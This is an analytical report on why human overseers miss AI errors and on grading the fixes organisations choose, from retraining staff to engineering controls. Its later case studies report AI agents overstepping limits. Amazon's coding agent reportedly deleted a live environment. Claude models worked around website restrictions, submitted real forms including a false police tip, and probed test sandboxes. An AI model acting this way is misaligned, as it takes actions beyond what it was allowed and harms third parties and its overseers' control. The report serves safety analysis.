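# When fixes to AI failures place the burden on human overseers

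## Why people miss the errors of systems they oversee

Organisations that use AI systems for consequential work usually expect a person, the overseer, to notice and correct the systems' errors. For example, a radiologist examines a scan that software has already marked, or a caseworker signs off a benefit decision that an algorithm proposed. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes a clause of the Act that concerns overseers' awareness of their own tendency to over-rely on the output.

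Eventually a system makes an error and its overseer fails to stop it. The organisation must then choose a corrective action, a step to prevent the failure from recurring. It can change the system, for instance by correcting the software or no longer using it for cases it handles badly. Or it can leave the system unchanged and ask the overseer to do better, usually through training, a reminder or an extra review. Safety engineers place measures that depend on people's behaviour at the bottom of their ranking of safety measures, the hierarchy of controls.

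Whether asking overseers to do better can work depends on why they missed the error. Information might help if they missed it out of ignorance, but psychologists who have studied people working with automated systems, first in aviation and later in medicine, mostly attribute missed errors to where people's attention goes when a machine is nearly always right.

### Bias, complacency and the errors they lead to

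Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the evidence warrants. Automation complacency means checking a system less than its actual reliability calls for, so it affects whether people look closely at an output at all rather than how they weigh it.

Researchers do not fully agree on what counts as complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reports that in most definitions, a person is monitoring an automated system, monitors it less often than they should, and performs badly as a result. Some researchers object that the last condition is circular, because nobody could diagnose complacency until something had gone wrong. They would instead compare how often the person checks with the best rate for that system, and the definition given earlier in this report follows their approach. A missed error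 does not prove to an investigator that the overseer was complacent, because someone who checks a sensible sample of outputs will still miss some errors.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms that the resulting mistakes take. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it, as when a writer types "form" for "from" and overlooks it because the spellchecker does not underline it. A commission error is following wrong automated advice, as when the writer accepts a suggestion that changes a colleague's surname to a different word. The paper cites a far more serious commission error at the British Post Office, where trust in a faulty accounting system (not an AI) led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters.

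Overseers can accept wrong AI output, which is called over-reliance, but they can also reject correct output, which is called under-reliance. The distinction goes back to Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. Under-reliance does harm because the AI's advice is often good. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. A corrective action that simply made radiologists distrust the software could eliminate that gain.

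### How attention drifts from a reliable system

The most influential explanation comes from Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They reviewed the experiments on complacency and bias, which researchers had mostly treated separately, and argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

The process begins with a system that usually works. Suppose it errs once in 200 cases and its overseer sees 40 cases a day. An overseer who checks every case then finds about one error a week, and the other 199 checks turn up nothing. The overseer comes to trust the system, and at this stage that trust is justified.

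Overseers also miss errors because they have other work to do. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Operators tend to favor the manual tasks, since nobody else will do them and the automated task seems to need no help. Merritt and colleagues note that this can be a rational way to divide effort, particularly when the system is highly reliable. But it still means that overseers check the system less, so when a rare failure comes, they are attending mostly to something else and miss it.

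Merritt and colleagues describe several experiments that fit this sequence. In one, participants who had several tasks at once were most complacent when the automation's reliability was high and constant. When they had only the automated task to watch, its reliability made no difference. Eye-tracking researchers have found that operators who missed automation failures looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Two teams then moved that display to the centre of the screen, but this did not help. Merritt and colleagues conclude that complacency depends on where people direct their attention, not only on where they look. Making an alert bigger or more central may therefore help less than designers expect.

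The account needs a small adjustment for commission errors, because the overseer is looking at the advice but giving too little attention to the evidence against it, such as the scan itself.

Knowing about the danger does not reliably protect people from it. Kahn and colleagues describe how Jon McNeill, then president of the carmaker Tesla, tried its Autopilot driver-assistance system in 2016. He wrote in an email that he became "so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits" because he was absorbed in emails and calls, and added that he knew this was not a recommended use. This is only an anecdote, but few drivers probably had better access to information about the system's limits.

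Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that complacency affects both novices and experts and "cannot be overcome with simple practice". Automation bias also affects both, and it "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They found it in teams as well as individuals, so adding a second reviewer may not solve the problem. If they are right, many corrective actions do not work as intended. But their review predates most of the research on modern AI, and they ruled out only "simple" practice, so more demanding practice might help. Later sections compare their conclusion with newer experiments, covering instruction and practice with failures separately.

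### How much accuracy people lose

Some of the clearest measurements come from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what they were told was an AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings, which guides follow-up care. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to give the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

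The radiologists did well when the suggestion was right and badly when it was wrong. The table shows the average share of mammograms each group rated correctly.

| Experience of readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 readers) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11 readers) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5 readers) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group, whose years of practice no training course can supply, lost nearly half its accuracy. These readers had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release on the study from the radiological society RSNA.

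These figures do not measure how often radiologists make mistakes in a clinic. The researchers simulated the AI and chose its errors. Sánchez points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that the readers' decisions had no consequences for any patient. The high error rate gave readers more chances to become suspicious than they would have at work, and people tend to catch more of a system's failures when it fails often, so rarer errors might be missed even more often. But radiologists may take more care when a real patient is involved. The study also had no unaided readings for comparison, so part of the gap between 80% and 20% may be the help that readers got from correct suggestions.

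A later experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They interpreted 60 cases without AI, and then the same cases six weeks later with a commercial system, while a camera tracked their eyes. The cases included 14 cancers that the software had failed to flag. The median share of these cancers that readers caught fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The additional misses are omission errors. Readers also fixated on these images slightly less often with the AI, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47 without it.

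Commission errors, however, did not increase. On the 14 cancer-free cases that the software wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. Readers can examine and reject a visible prompt, but they have no prompt to examine when the software misses a cancer. The exact sizes of these effects deserve little weight, because the study had only ten readers, used a test set deliberately full of AI errors, and always put the AI-assisted round second. The difference between the two kinds of error is still useful for planning a fix, because teaching readers to question the software's prompts would not help them find the cancers it leaves unmarked.

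The shift of attention that causes these misses is also part of how such software helps, because it is efficient when the flags are in the right places. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports a study by Jessie Gommers and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center, in which radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast.

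How far expertise protects people is less settled than Parasuraman and Manzey's summary suggests. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans with and without AI. On scans where the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 7 of 30 when they saw the AI's marks. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without the AI. So some experts can resist some false alarms. The British readers, most of them highly experienced, also coped with false alarms but missed problems that the software did not flag.

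It may not matter much whether advice comes from a machine or a person. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their diagnoses suffered to a similar extent. If the source matters little, warnings about the peculiarities of AI address only part of the problem.

Both mammography experiments nonetheless prompted calls for education. In the RSNA release, Dratsch listed possible safeguards, including teaching users how the system reasons, showing them its confidence, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. In an editorial on the British study, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the radiologist Paola Clauser called for future work to raise radiologists' awareness of automation bias. Neither experiment tested whether these measures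 help.

### Automation bias with current AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, concludes that the automation bias seen with autopilots persists with chatbots and other recent AI systems. It cites evidence from AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and from everyday writing, where people who used a chatbot shifted their opinions towards those the model suggested. Evidence from tasks that involve generative AI has accumulated since the previous edition in January 2025. According to the report, the strength and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

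Bengio and colleagues also warn that overseers may gradually lose the skill they need to catch errors. They cite a study of clinicians whose unaided detection of tumours fell after several months of working with AI. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Because this was a before-and-after comparison over a few months, a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

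*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on automation bias with 2,784 participants. Online workers in the United States checked carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers varied whether the first three figures were right, whether participants who rejected a figure also had to supply the correct one, and whether accuracy earned a bonus.

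In a study by Beck and colleagues, participants made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions when rejecting a figure meant extra work. An organisation can easily build this burden into a corrective action without noticing, for example by demanding a written justification each time an overseer overrules the system. The strongest predictor of performance was the participant's attitude to AI, which the researchers had measured in a survey a week earlier. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation over-relied on it. The study doesn't show whether training people to be sceptical would help, because the researchers did not try to change anyone's attitude, and people who arrive sceptical may differ from the rest in other ways. The researchers also tried paying participants for accuracy, but the bonus had no consistent effect.

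## How the hierarchy of controls ranks the possible fixes

The hierarchy of controls ranks fixes largely by how much each depends on people doing the right thing every time. This makes it easier to compare fixes as different as withdrawing an AI tool and reminding staff to check its output. Hospitals have their own version, the action hierarchy, for deciding what to change after a patient is harmed.

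### The five levels in workplace safety

The standard version comes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's research agency for safety at work. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* gives five levels, with the preferred one first:

1. Elimination removes the hazard, for instance by changing a process so that it no longer needs a toxic chemical.
2. Substitution replaces the source of the hazard with something safer, such as plant-based printing ink instead of solvent-based ink.
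3. Engineering controls keep the hazard away from workers, for example with barriers or ventilation.
4. Administrative controls change how people work. They include training, job rotation, rest breaks and limits on who may enter a dangerous area.
5. Personal protective equipment, such as a respirator or hard hat, is the last barrier between the hazard and the worker.

NIOSH prefers the first three levels because they work "without significant human interaction". Administrative controls and protective equipment need continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. A guard over a saw blade protects a worker even when they are tired, but a rule about keeping hands clear works only while the worker follows it.

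The higher levels are not always practical. Elimination and substitution can be the simplest and cheapest options while a process is still being designed, but they are often the hardest to add once the process exists, as it always does by the time corrective action is needed. Engineering controls can cost more at first than training or protective equipment, but they tend to cost less to run.

The ranking is older than NIOSH's current version, but its exact origin is unclear. *A deeper look at the hierarchy of controls*, a history from the protective-clothing company NSA, dates its formal introduction to around 1950. Wikipedia's *Hierarchy of hazard controls* describes it as growing more gradually out of several practices that ranked protective measures by reliability. Neither is a strong source. By 1985 the ranking was established enough for the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment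 (OTA) to give it a chapter in a report on workplace injury and illness.

### The three grades in hospitals

In 2001 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national network of hospitals, modelled its action hierarchy on the NIOSH ranking. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015) reproduces the hierarchy with examples. RCA2 is a guide to root cause analysis, the investigation hospitals carry out after an accident or a near miss. The foundation added "actions" to the name because these investigations often failed to stop the same thing happening again.

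Stronger actions rely least on people remembering to do a task correctly. One example is tubing with connectors that fit only the right device. Engineers call this a forcing function because it makes the wrong action impossible. Other stronger actions include replacing revolving doors with powered sliding ones to prevent falls, removing unnecessary steps from a process, and using one model of medication pump throughout a hospital.

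Intermediate actions make it easier for people to do the right thing, but people still have to do it. They include checklists, extra staff at busy times, quiet rooms for programming pumps, and computer alerts about dangerous drug interactions. Weaker actions rely most on memory and care. The foundation lists double checks, warnings, new procedures or policies, and training in this group.

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* (2019) grades three fixes for one accident, in which a patient slid off a chair while nurses were washing him. The stronger action is to use a shower chair with secure straps. The intermediate one is to identify patients likely to fall and assign extra staff to help them shower. The weaker one is to retrain the nurses in the correct procedure.

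The National Patient Safety Foundation grades training low. It reasons that if a well-meaning, well-trained person makes an error in ordinary working conditions, something about those conditions made the error likely. Training that person may stop them repeating it, but colleagues in the same position can still make it. Training everyone is not a lasting solution either, because staff leave and memories of the event fade.

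The foundation counts "tangible involvement by leadership" as a stronger action, which fits the scheme poorly because that involvement depends entirely on what managers choose to do. It may rank so high because managers can buy equipment and balance workloads. But a promise of leadership support in a corrective plan deserves less confidence than a connector that cannot fit the wrong tube.

Anyone reading a published grade needs to know which scale produced it, because the same fix can rank differently on different scales. A forcing function is a "stronger action" on the VA's scale. But some healthcare researchers merge the five NIOSH levels into three tiers, as *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* describes, with elimination and substitution together at the top. On that scale, a forcing function falls in the middle tier with other engineering controls.

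### Where fixes for AI failures fall

These rankings do not explicitly cover AI fixes, so ranking those fixes requires some analogy. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to write to claimants about overpayments, and the system demands money from people who owe nothing. The office could withdraw the system, or replace it with simpler software that fills in a fixed template from the case record. It could remove the system's permission to send letters. Because deductions are hard to reverse, it could also make its payment software block them until the claimant has had time to appeal. It could retrain the model on corrected cases. Or it could leave the software alone and try to change what its caseworkers do, with an on-screen warning, a new policy, a second reviewer or a training course.

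| Fix | Five levels | Action hierarchy | Nearest entry in the action hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the tool | Elimination | Stronger | Simplifying the process |
| Using a simpler tool | Substitution | Stronger, if tested with users | New device with usability testing |
| Removing permissions | Engineering control | Stronger | Forcing function |
| Blocking irreversible actions | Engineering control | Stronger | Forcing function |
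| Model retraining | Substitution, if the new model proves safer | Intermediate | Software modification |
| Warnings | Administrative control | Weaker; some computer alerts are intermediate | Warnings |
| A new policy | Administrative control | Weaker | New procedure or policy |
| A second reviewer | Administrative control | Weaker; intermediate if independent | Double check, or redundancy |
| Staff training | Administrative control | Weaker; intermediate if simulation-based with refreshers and observation | Training |

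Withdrawing a tool eliminates its errors, but the people who take over its work will make errors too. A hospital that withdrew its mammography software, for example, could lose the extra detections seen in the Swedish trial. NIOSH advises employers to compare a substitute's new risks with the original ones, and the same comparison makes sense before withdrawing a tool.

Removing an AI system's permissions differs from an administrative control because it works without anyone having to obey. NIOSH classes limits on access to dangerous areas as administrative controls, but those limits depend on workers following them. If the benefits office revokes the AI system's access to the mail server, the system cannot send a letter. Adding "do not send letters" to the system's instructions is closer to a policy, because it works only when the model complies.

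Even a real block can leave the burden on the overseer. If the AI system can no longer send letters, each letter might wait for a caseworker to press "send", and stopping a wrong demand would then depend on the caseworker noticing it. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2017), a study of safety measures planned by teams in four British hospitals, describes a similar arrangement. One team introduced prescribing software that would not release a prescription until a pharmacist had checked it, and the researchers classed this as an engineering control. The software can guarantee that a check takes place, but not that the pharmacist will notice an error. People are likely to become complacent at an approval step like this. One way to test a proposed fix is to ask whether it would still prevent the harm if the overseer approved everything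 without reading it.

Retraining the model changes the system without adding to the overseer's tasks. The closest entry in the action hierarchy is software modification, which is an intermediate action. On the five levels of the hierarchy of controls, retraining most resembles substitution, because one model replaces another. But it counts as substitution only if tests show that the new model is safer. The new model may make fewer of the errors that prompted the fix but more of another kind, which overseers have not learned to expect. Overseers may also check less if errors become rarer overall.

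Warnings are hard to place because the published examples conflict. The action hierarchy grades caution labels and audible alarms as weaker, but computer alerts about drug interactions as intermediate. *Pharmaceutical Interventions for Inpatients with Liver Cirrhosis and Liver Transplantation*, a review that uses the five levels, counts software that warns of an overdose as an engineering control. The content of the warning probably matters most. A permanent banner saying that AI can make mistakes is a caution label, and caseworkers will soon stop noticing it. An alert that appears only when the sum in a letter doesn't match the case record points to a specific discrepancy, so an intermediate grade is reasonable, even though caseworkers can still dismiss it, as they can the banner.

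The usual form of second review, in which one person checks another's answer, ranks low. The National Patient Safety Foundation's guide classes it as a weaker action, a "double check", when one person works out a drug dose and another looks over the sum, but as an intermediate action, "redundancy", when two nurses each calculate the dose independently. The guide does not explain the difference, but a likely reason is that someone who has seen an answer tends to start from it.

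Most second reviews of AI output are double checks, because the reviewer sees both the AI's answer and the first overseer's approval. For the review to count as redundancy, the second caseworker in the benefits office would have to work out what the claimant owes before seeing the letter. That takes much longer than glancing at a colleague's work, so an organisation that promises an "independent" review should budget for the extra time.

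Staff training also has two grades. The foundation rates ordinary training, such as a demonstration of how to use difficult medical equipment, as a weaker action. It rates simulation-based training as intermediate, but only when the hospital adds periodic refresher sessions and observes staff. In its example, staff practise handing patients over to colleagues in a simulated ward and then discuss how it went. For caseworkers, the equivalent would be repeated practice on realistic letters, some of them wrong, with feedback on what they missed. A single online course with a quiz would not qualify. A later section covers whether such practice helps overseers catch AI errors.

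Protective equipment is not in the table because it has no clear counterpart. A respirator protects the person who wears it, but AI errors usually harm someone other than the overseer, such as a patient or claimant. If anything, the overseer is like the equipment, as the last barrier between the error and the person it would hurt. NIOSH notes that protective equipment works only when workers use it correctly and consistently, and that employers should not rely on it alone when other effective controls are available.

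### What evidence supports the order

Much of the case for the ranking rests on three assumptions that Liberati and colleagues set out. The first is that incidents happen because people are exposed to hazards, so removing the hazard should work best. The second is that people are fallible, so measures that do not depend on their behaviour should fail less often. The third is that measures higher up the ranking are usually harder to design and introduce. The argument is plausible, but it does not show how large the differences are or whether they hold for every kind of work.

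Wikipedia's statement that the order does not rest on evidence about effectiveness is too strong, at least for accidents at work. In *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) reviewed 100 studies of 120 safety measures and found that engineering controls reduced accidents more than other approaches did, particularly when the controls worked whether or not workers decided to use them. That finding directly supports the reasoning behind the ranking. They also found strong evidence that measures aimed at a group or a whole organisation have larger effects than those aimed at individuals.

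The review has limits as a guide to AI oversight. Only about a third of the studies were of high quality, and the search for studies ended in July 2015, according to the Campbell Collaboration, the research network that published the review. The researchers counted elimination and substitution as engineering controls, so this result cannot show that the top three levels are in the right order. They also studied accidents at work, and avoiding a fall is quite different from noticing a missed cancer, as a radiologist must.

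Evidence from hospitals is closer to the subject but much weaker. The National Patient Safety Foundation supports its view that training and policy changes are unlikely to be enough alone by citing a study of harmful or potentially harmful medication events in VA hospitals. In that study, *Effective interventions and implementation strategies to reduce adverse drug events* (2008), Mills, Neily and colleagues collected 993 corrective actions from the hospitals' investigations. They then asked safety managers at 119 hospitals, in interviews, how well each action had worked, from "much worse than before" to "much better".

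Of these actions, 560 addressed a root cause, were fully carried out, and had their effect measured by the hospital. Among them, training was less likely than other actions to get the best rating. Better equipment, changes to bedside care, and alerts and forcing functions in drug-ordering software were associated with improvement. This broadly matches the action hierarchy.

But the associations were very small. The correlation was −0.12 for training and about 0.10 for each of the others, and a correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation in the ratings. The ratings were the managers' own judgements, and managers who had learned that training is a weak fix might have rated it accordingly. The researchers declared that they worked for the VA, which created the action hierarchy. The correlation for training shows only that managers were less likely to rate it a great success, though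 the researchers' conclusion that "training without action was associated with worse outcomes" may suggest that it did harm.

An action's success was much more closely related to whether hospitals carried it out at all, with a correlation of 0.46 between implementation and improvement across the full set of actions. Equipment and computer changes were also slightly harder to implement than other actions. A fix's strong grade therefore matters only if the organisation will complete the fix.

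No study described here tests the ranking on AI overseers. The best reason to apply it to them is that it rests on the assumption that people's attention is unreliable, which matches what the experiments on automation bias found. The ranking is therefore a sensible starting point, but it does not prove that a particular system change will work better than a particular training programme.

### When a higher-ranked fix does worse

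Liberati and colleagues argue that the ranking is based on the type of fix, regardless of how well it is designed and carried out. They sorted 42 planned safety measures into the NIOSH levels, and 35 were administrative controls, which rank among the weakest. These included a trolley stocked with equipment for treating sepsis, less noise during important tasks, senior nurses on the ward, and a noticeboard naming the month's best performer. These measures seem unlikely to be equally ineffective. Some would also rank differently in the action hierarchy, where removing distractions is an intermediate action.

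They also object that the ranking does not account for whether a fix suits the problem. Training may work better than an engineering control when a failure happens because staff do not know a procedure. Suppose the caseworkers approved wrong demands because nobody had told them that wage records reach the AI system a month late. Telling them would address the cause. If they knew about the delay but approved letters without looking, telling them again would probably achieve little. Psychologists attribute most missed AI errors to problems with attention, so training will often be a poor fit, but an investigation has to establish the cause in each case.

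An engineering control can also make things worse. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia*, a review of ways to reduce medication errors, reports that computerised prescribing with built-in advice can reduce harm from drugs in hospitals, but also notes reports of higher error rates where hospitals had trouble introducing it. A careful paper procedure could well be safer than prescribing software that confuses staff.

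Software that makes an AI's overseers write a justification before they can overrule it is a forcing function, so it counts as a stronger action by type. But the extra work would probably let more errors through, as it did in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

NIOSH's guidance allows for this objection. According to the guidance, the most effective engineering controls block the hazard at its source, need little action from users, prevent users from interfering with them, and do not make the work harder. The compulsory justification fails to meet at least two of these criteria, because it demands more from overseers and makes their work harder. As a forcing function, it should hinder the harmful action, but it hinders the protective one instead.

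Liberati and colleagues conclude that applying the ranking directly adds little value in hospitals, and they prefer schemes that sort safety measures without ranking them. Their evidence doesn't support going that far, because they classified planned measures without comparing how well they worked, so their study cannot show that the order is wrong on average. They also mention a milder use, in which investigators work through the types of control as prompts. In one study, this led people to propose more fixes and more varied ones.

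Researchers still use the ranking. In *From safety science to operational reality*, Peerally, Sutton and colleagues (2026) use the VA's version to grade recommendations from England's national patient safety investigators, and describe it as a standardised measure of strength. Peerally also co-wrote the 2017 critique. The new study adds that a national body may reasonably recommend a policy or training and expect hospitals to turn it into something stronger, although the researchers' interviews suggest that this is far from straightforward.

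### Combining weaker and stronger actions

The organisations that promote the action hierarchy still allow hospitals to use weaker actions. The Joint Commission's *Development of Strong Corrective Actions* (2016), guidance from the main US hospital accreditor, says that training and policy changes are often necessary to establish skills and expectations but are unlikely to be enough alone. It therefore asks hospitals to take at least one stronger or intermediate action for each root cause and to add weaker ones where they are useful.

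Weaker actions can also cover the time before a better fix is ready. The *Action hierarchy tool* from the Betsy Lehman Center, the patient safety agency in Massachusetts, notes that system changes are often harder to engineer. A benefits office might need months to replace its letter-writing software, and asking caseworkers to check every demand in the meantime is better than doing nothing. The temporary measure could become permanent, so the plan needs a date for the replacement and a named person responsible for it.

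The Joint Commission's requirement is stricter than RCA2's, which is only one stronger or intermediate action per review. Mills and colleagues studied VA investigations of single events, which found an average of 2.8 root causes. A hospital could meet the RCA2 minimum by taking a stronger or intermediate action on one of three causes and using only training for the other two.

Both requirements accept an intermediate action, which is a weak standard for AI oversight. A checklist counts as one, but a caseworker who has stopped reading the letters can still tick its boxes. In the case of the late wage records, a briefing would tell current caseworkers about the delay. The office could also program the system to hold back any demand until the month's wage records have arrived, which would work even for caseworkers who missed the briefing or joined later.

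## Sorting the fixes made after four AI failures

After an AI failure, an organisation often announces several corrective actions at once, and these can belong on different levels of the hierarchy of controls. A plan may combine a training course with a restriction on the system, or call another person's signature a "safeguard". Anyone judging the plan should therefore grade each action separately.

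The four public cases below come from cloud computing, AI testing, policing and driving. They illustrate how to sort fixes, but because they were hand-picked, they cannot show how common each kind of fix is. The grades are judgements by analogy, since the organisations did not grade their own actions.

### Amazon's coding agent

In December 2025, an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours. It also reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the live system, and that the agent had decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in.

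Amazon rejected this account in a public reply. It blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that determines what a person or program may do). It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with an engineer working by hand. Amazon added that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. It called the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false".

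The two accounts differ more about blame than about events. An agent may have made a destructive choice, and a badly configured role may have allowed it to. Amazon's version is more useful for planning a fix, although it doesn't support the label "user error" very well. If any tool or tired engineer could have caused the same interruption, the permissions were the hazard, and asking users to be more careful would not fix them.

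Amazon said it had introduced numerous safeguards but named only one, mandatory peer review for access to production (the live systems that customers use). The Financial Times reported that the safeguards also included staff training, which is a weaker action.

Peer review is harder to grade. It is a double check, which is also a weaker action unless the reviewer works independently, and a colleague can approve a request without thinking hard about it. If the colleague approves only the access and not each later command, they do so before anyone knows how the agent will use it.

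A stronger fix would narrow the role. Amazon could permit coding agents to propose deleting a live environment but not to carry out the deletion. It could also make deletions reversible for a day or two to limit the damage from a wrong one. Both are engineering controls that would work even when the reviewer was busy. However, engineers would have to do more of the work they wanted the agent to do, and legitimate deletions would take longer. Amazon may have corrected the role as one of the safeguards it did not name, since it had diagnosed the role as misconfigured.

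The argument resumed in March 2026 over AI-assisted code changes. The Financial Times reported that Amazon had linked some recent outages to such changes and wanted senior engineers to approve those made by less experienced colleagues. Amazon disputed how much AI was to blame, and said its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have.

That remark suggests that limiting how far any one mistake can spread would be a better corrective action than requiring another signature. For example, a company can apply each change to a small part of the system first and stop automatically if errors rise there. This would contain a bad change even if a senior engineer had missed the problem. It would also make the dispute about AI less important, since the protection would be the same whether an agent or a person wrote the change.

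Little is publicly known about how well the December fixes worked. Later outages would not prove that peer review had failed, because they may have had other causes, and the two sides disagree about the causes. Amazon's statement that the December event was small is also not evidence that the safeguards would stop a larger one.

### Anthropic's tests on live websites

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, chose a very different kind of fix in October 2026. It reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. This happened both during evaluations, the tests a developer runs on its models, and while Anthropic's own staff were using Claude. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that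 the model submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions.

Fortune described one case in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal. But the company took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

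Anthropic described the failure mainly as the model's. It reported that in most of the cases Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. The company could still have responded by asking more of its staff, either by telling them to read the records of each evaluation sooner or by training them to recognise a test that had reached a real site. The two-month delay suggests that checking afterwards was a poor defence. Even a prompt check would have come too late for the Philadelphia police, because the form had already been sent.

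Instead, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is a stronger action on the action hierarchy. Its NIOSH level depends on how the hazard is described. Anthropic has eliminated the hazard if it is a test that runs on other people's websites. If the hazard is a model that works around restrictions, removing the connection is an engineering control, because the model is unchanged but is kept away from the people it could affect. The distinction matters little here, since under either description the fix would prevent the harm even if the person supervising a test approved everything without reading it.

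However, the suspension applies only to evaluations, while Anthropic's report also covered internal use. Staff who use Claude in their work may still need it to reach the web. For them, Anthropic could let the model open pages but block it from submitting forms, or let it submit forms only on approved sites. These would also be engineering controls, though less complete than cutting off web access.

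Evaluations also become harder, because a developer that wants to know how a model behaves on the web now has to build imitation websites, and the model may behave differently on those. It is uncertain how much this matters. In an assessment of some earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited the record of one test to make it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and took offensive actions anyway. One such test is weak evidence about ordinary browsing, but it suggests that making a situation look more real will not reliably make a model more careful.

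Those earlier incidents had already led to another fix. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions as they happen. It checks for attempts to aggressively probe or escape a testing environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks it before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

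The classifier is also an engineering control, because it blocks the action before sending the alert. If it only sent the alert, it would be a warning, and its value would depend on how quickly someone responded. But it can block only what it detects. It might well let through a model that fills in a form during a test with intentional web access, because the model did not obtain that access unexpectedly. Cutting the connection stops such actions without needing to detect them.

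Even a complete block needs checking. Anthropic ran automated monitors over records of its recent evaluations and found several configuration errors in its sandboxes, the sealed environments where it tests models. The models had used these errors, but without compromising any system outside the sandbox. Amazon attributed its interruption to the same sort of mistake, a permission that did not match what its engineers intended. So a plan that relies on a block should specify who will test it and how often.

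An evaluation without a connection cannot send a form to a police department, so in that sense the fix works immediately. It isn't clear how long it will last. Anthropic called it a suspension, and if access returns, protection will depend on whatever replaces the suspension.

### The Detroit face recognition settlement

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for shoplifting he had not committed, after face recognition software wrongly flagged him as the suspect. He sued. White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to change how its police use the technology.

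Facial recognition software compares a picture, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. If the thief is not in the database, the closest face belongs to someone else. Detectives are the overseers because they decide whether a match should count as evidence.

Williams's lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) blamed both the detective and the city. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the detective misled the magistrate judge who approved the arrest warrant by leaving information out of his application. The lawyers also alleged that the city had no policy on using face recognition and had failed to train its officers in the dangers of misusing it.

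The magistrate was in effect a second reviewer, and the review failed because reviewers who see only what the first person chose to pass on can't easily find what that person missed or left out. A third signature on the warrant would have had the same weakness.

The June 2024 settlement contains several kinds of fix. According to the ACLU of Michigan, it requires training for officers on the risks of face recognition, including its higher rate of misidentifying people of colour. It also bans lineups based on a face recognition lead alone, so police now need independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime before they ask a witness to pick someone out. The city must also audit every case since 2017 in which it used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant.

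Training is a weaker action here, as elsewhere, but it suits this failure better than it suits most missed AI errors. Williams said in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) that the police "thought this was some type of magic". Officers who think so need to learn that the software returns lookalikes. The lesson that errors are more likely for people of colour is less directly useful at the moment of decision, because a detective can't use it to determine whether a particular match is wrong.

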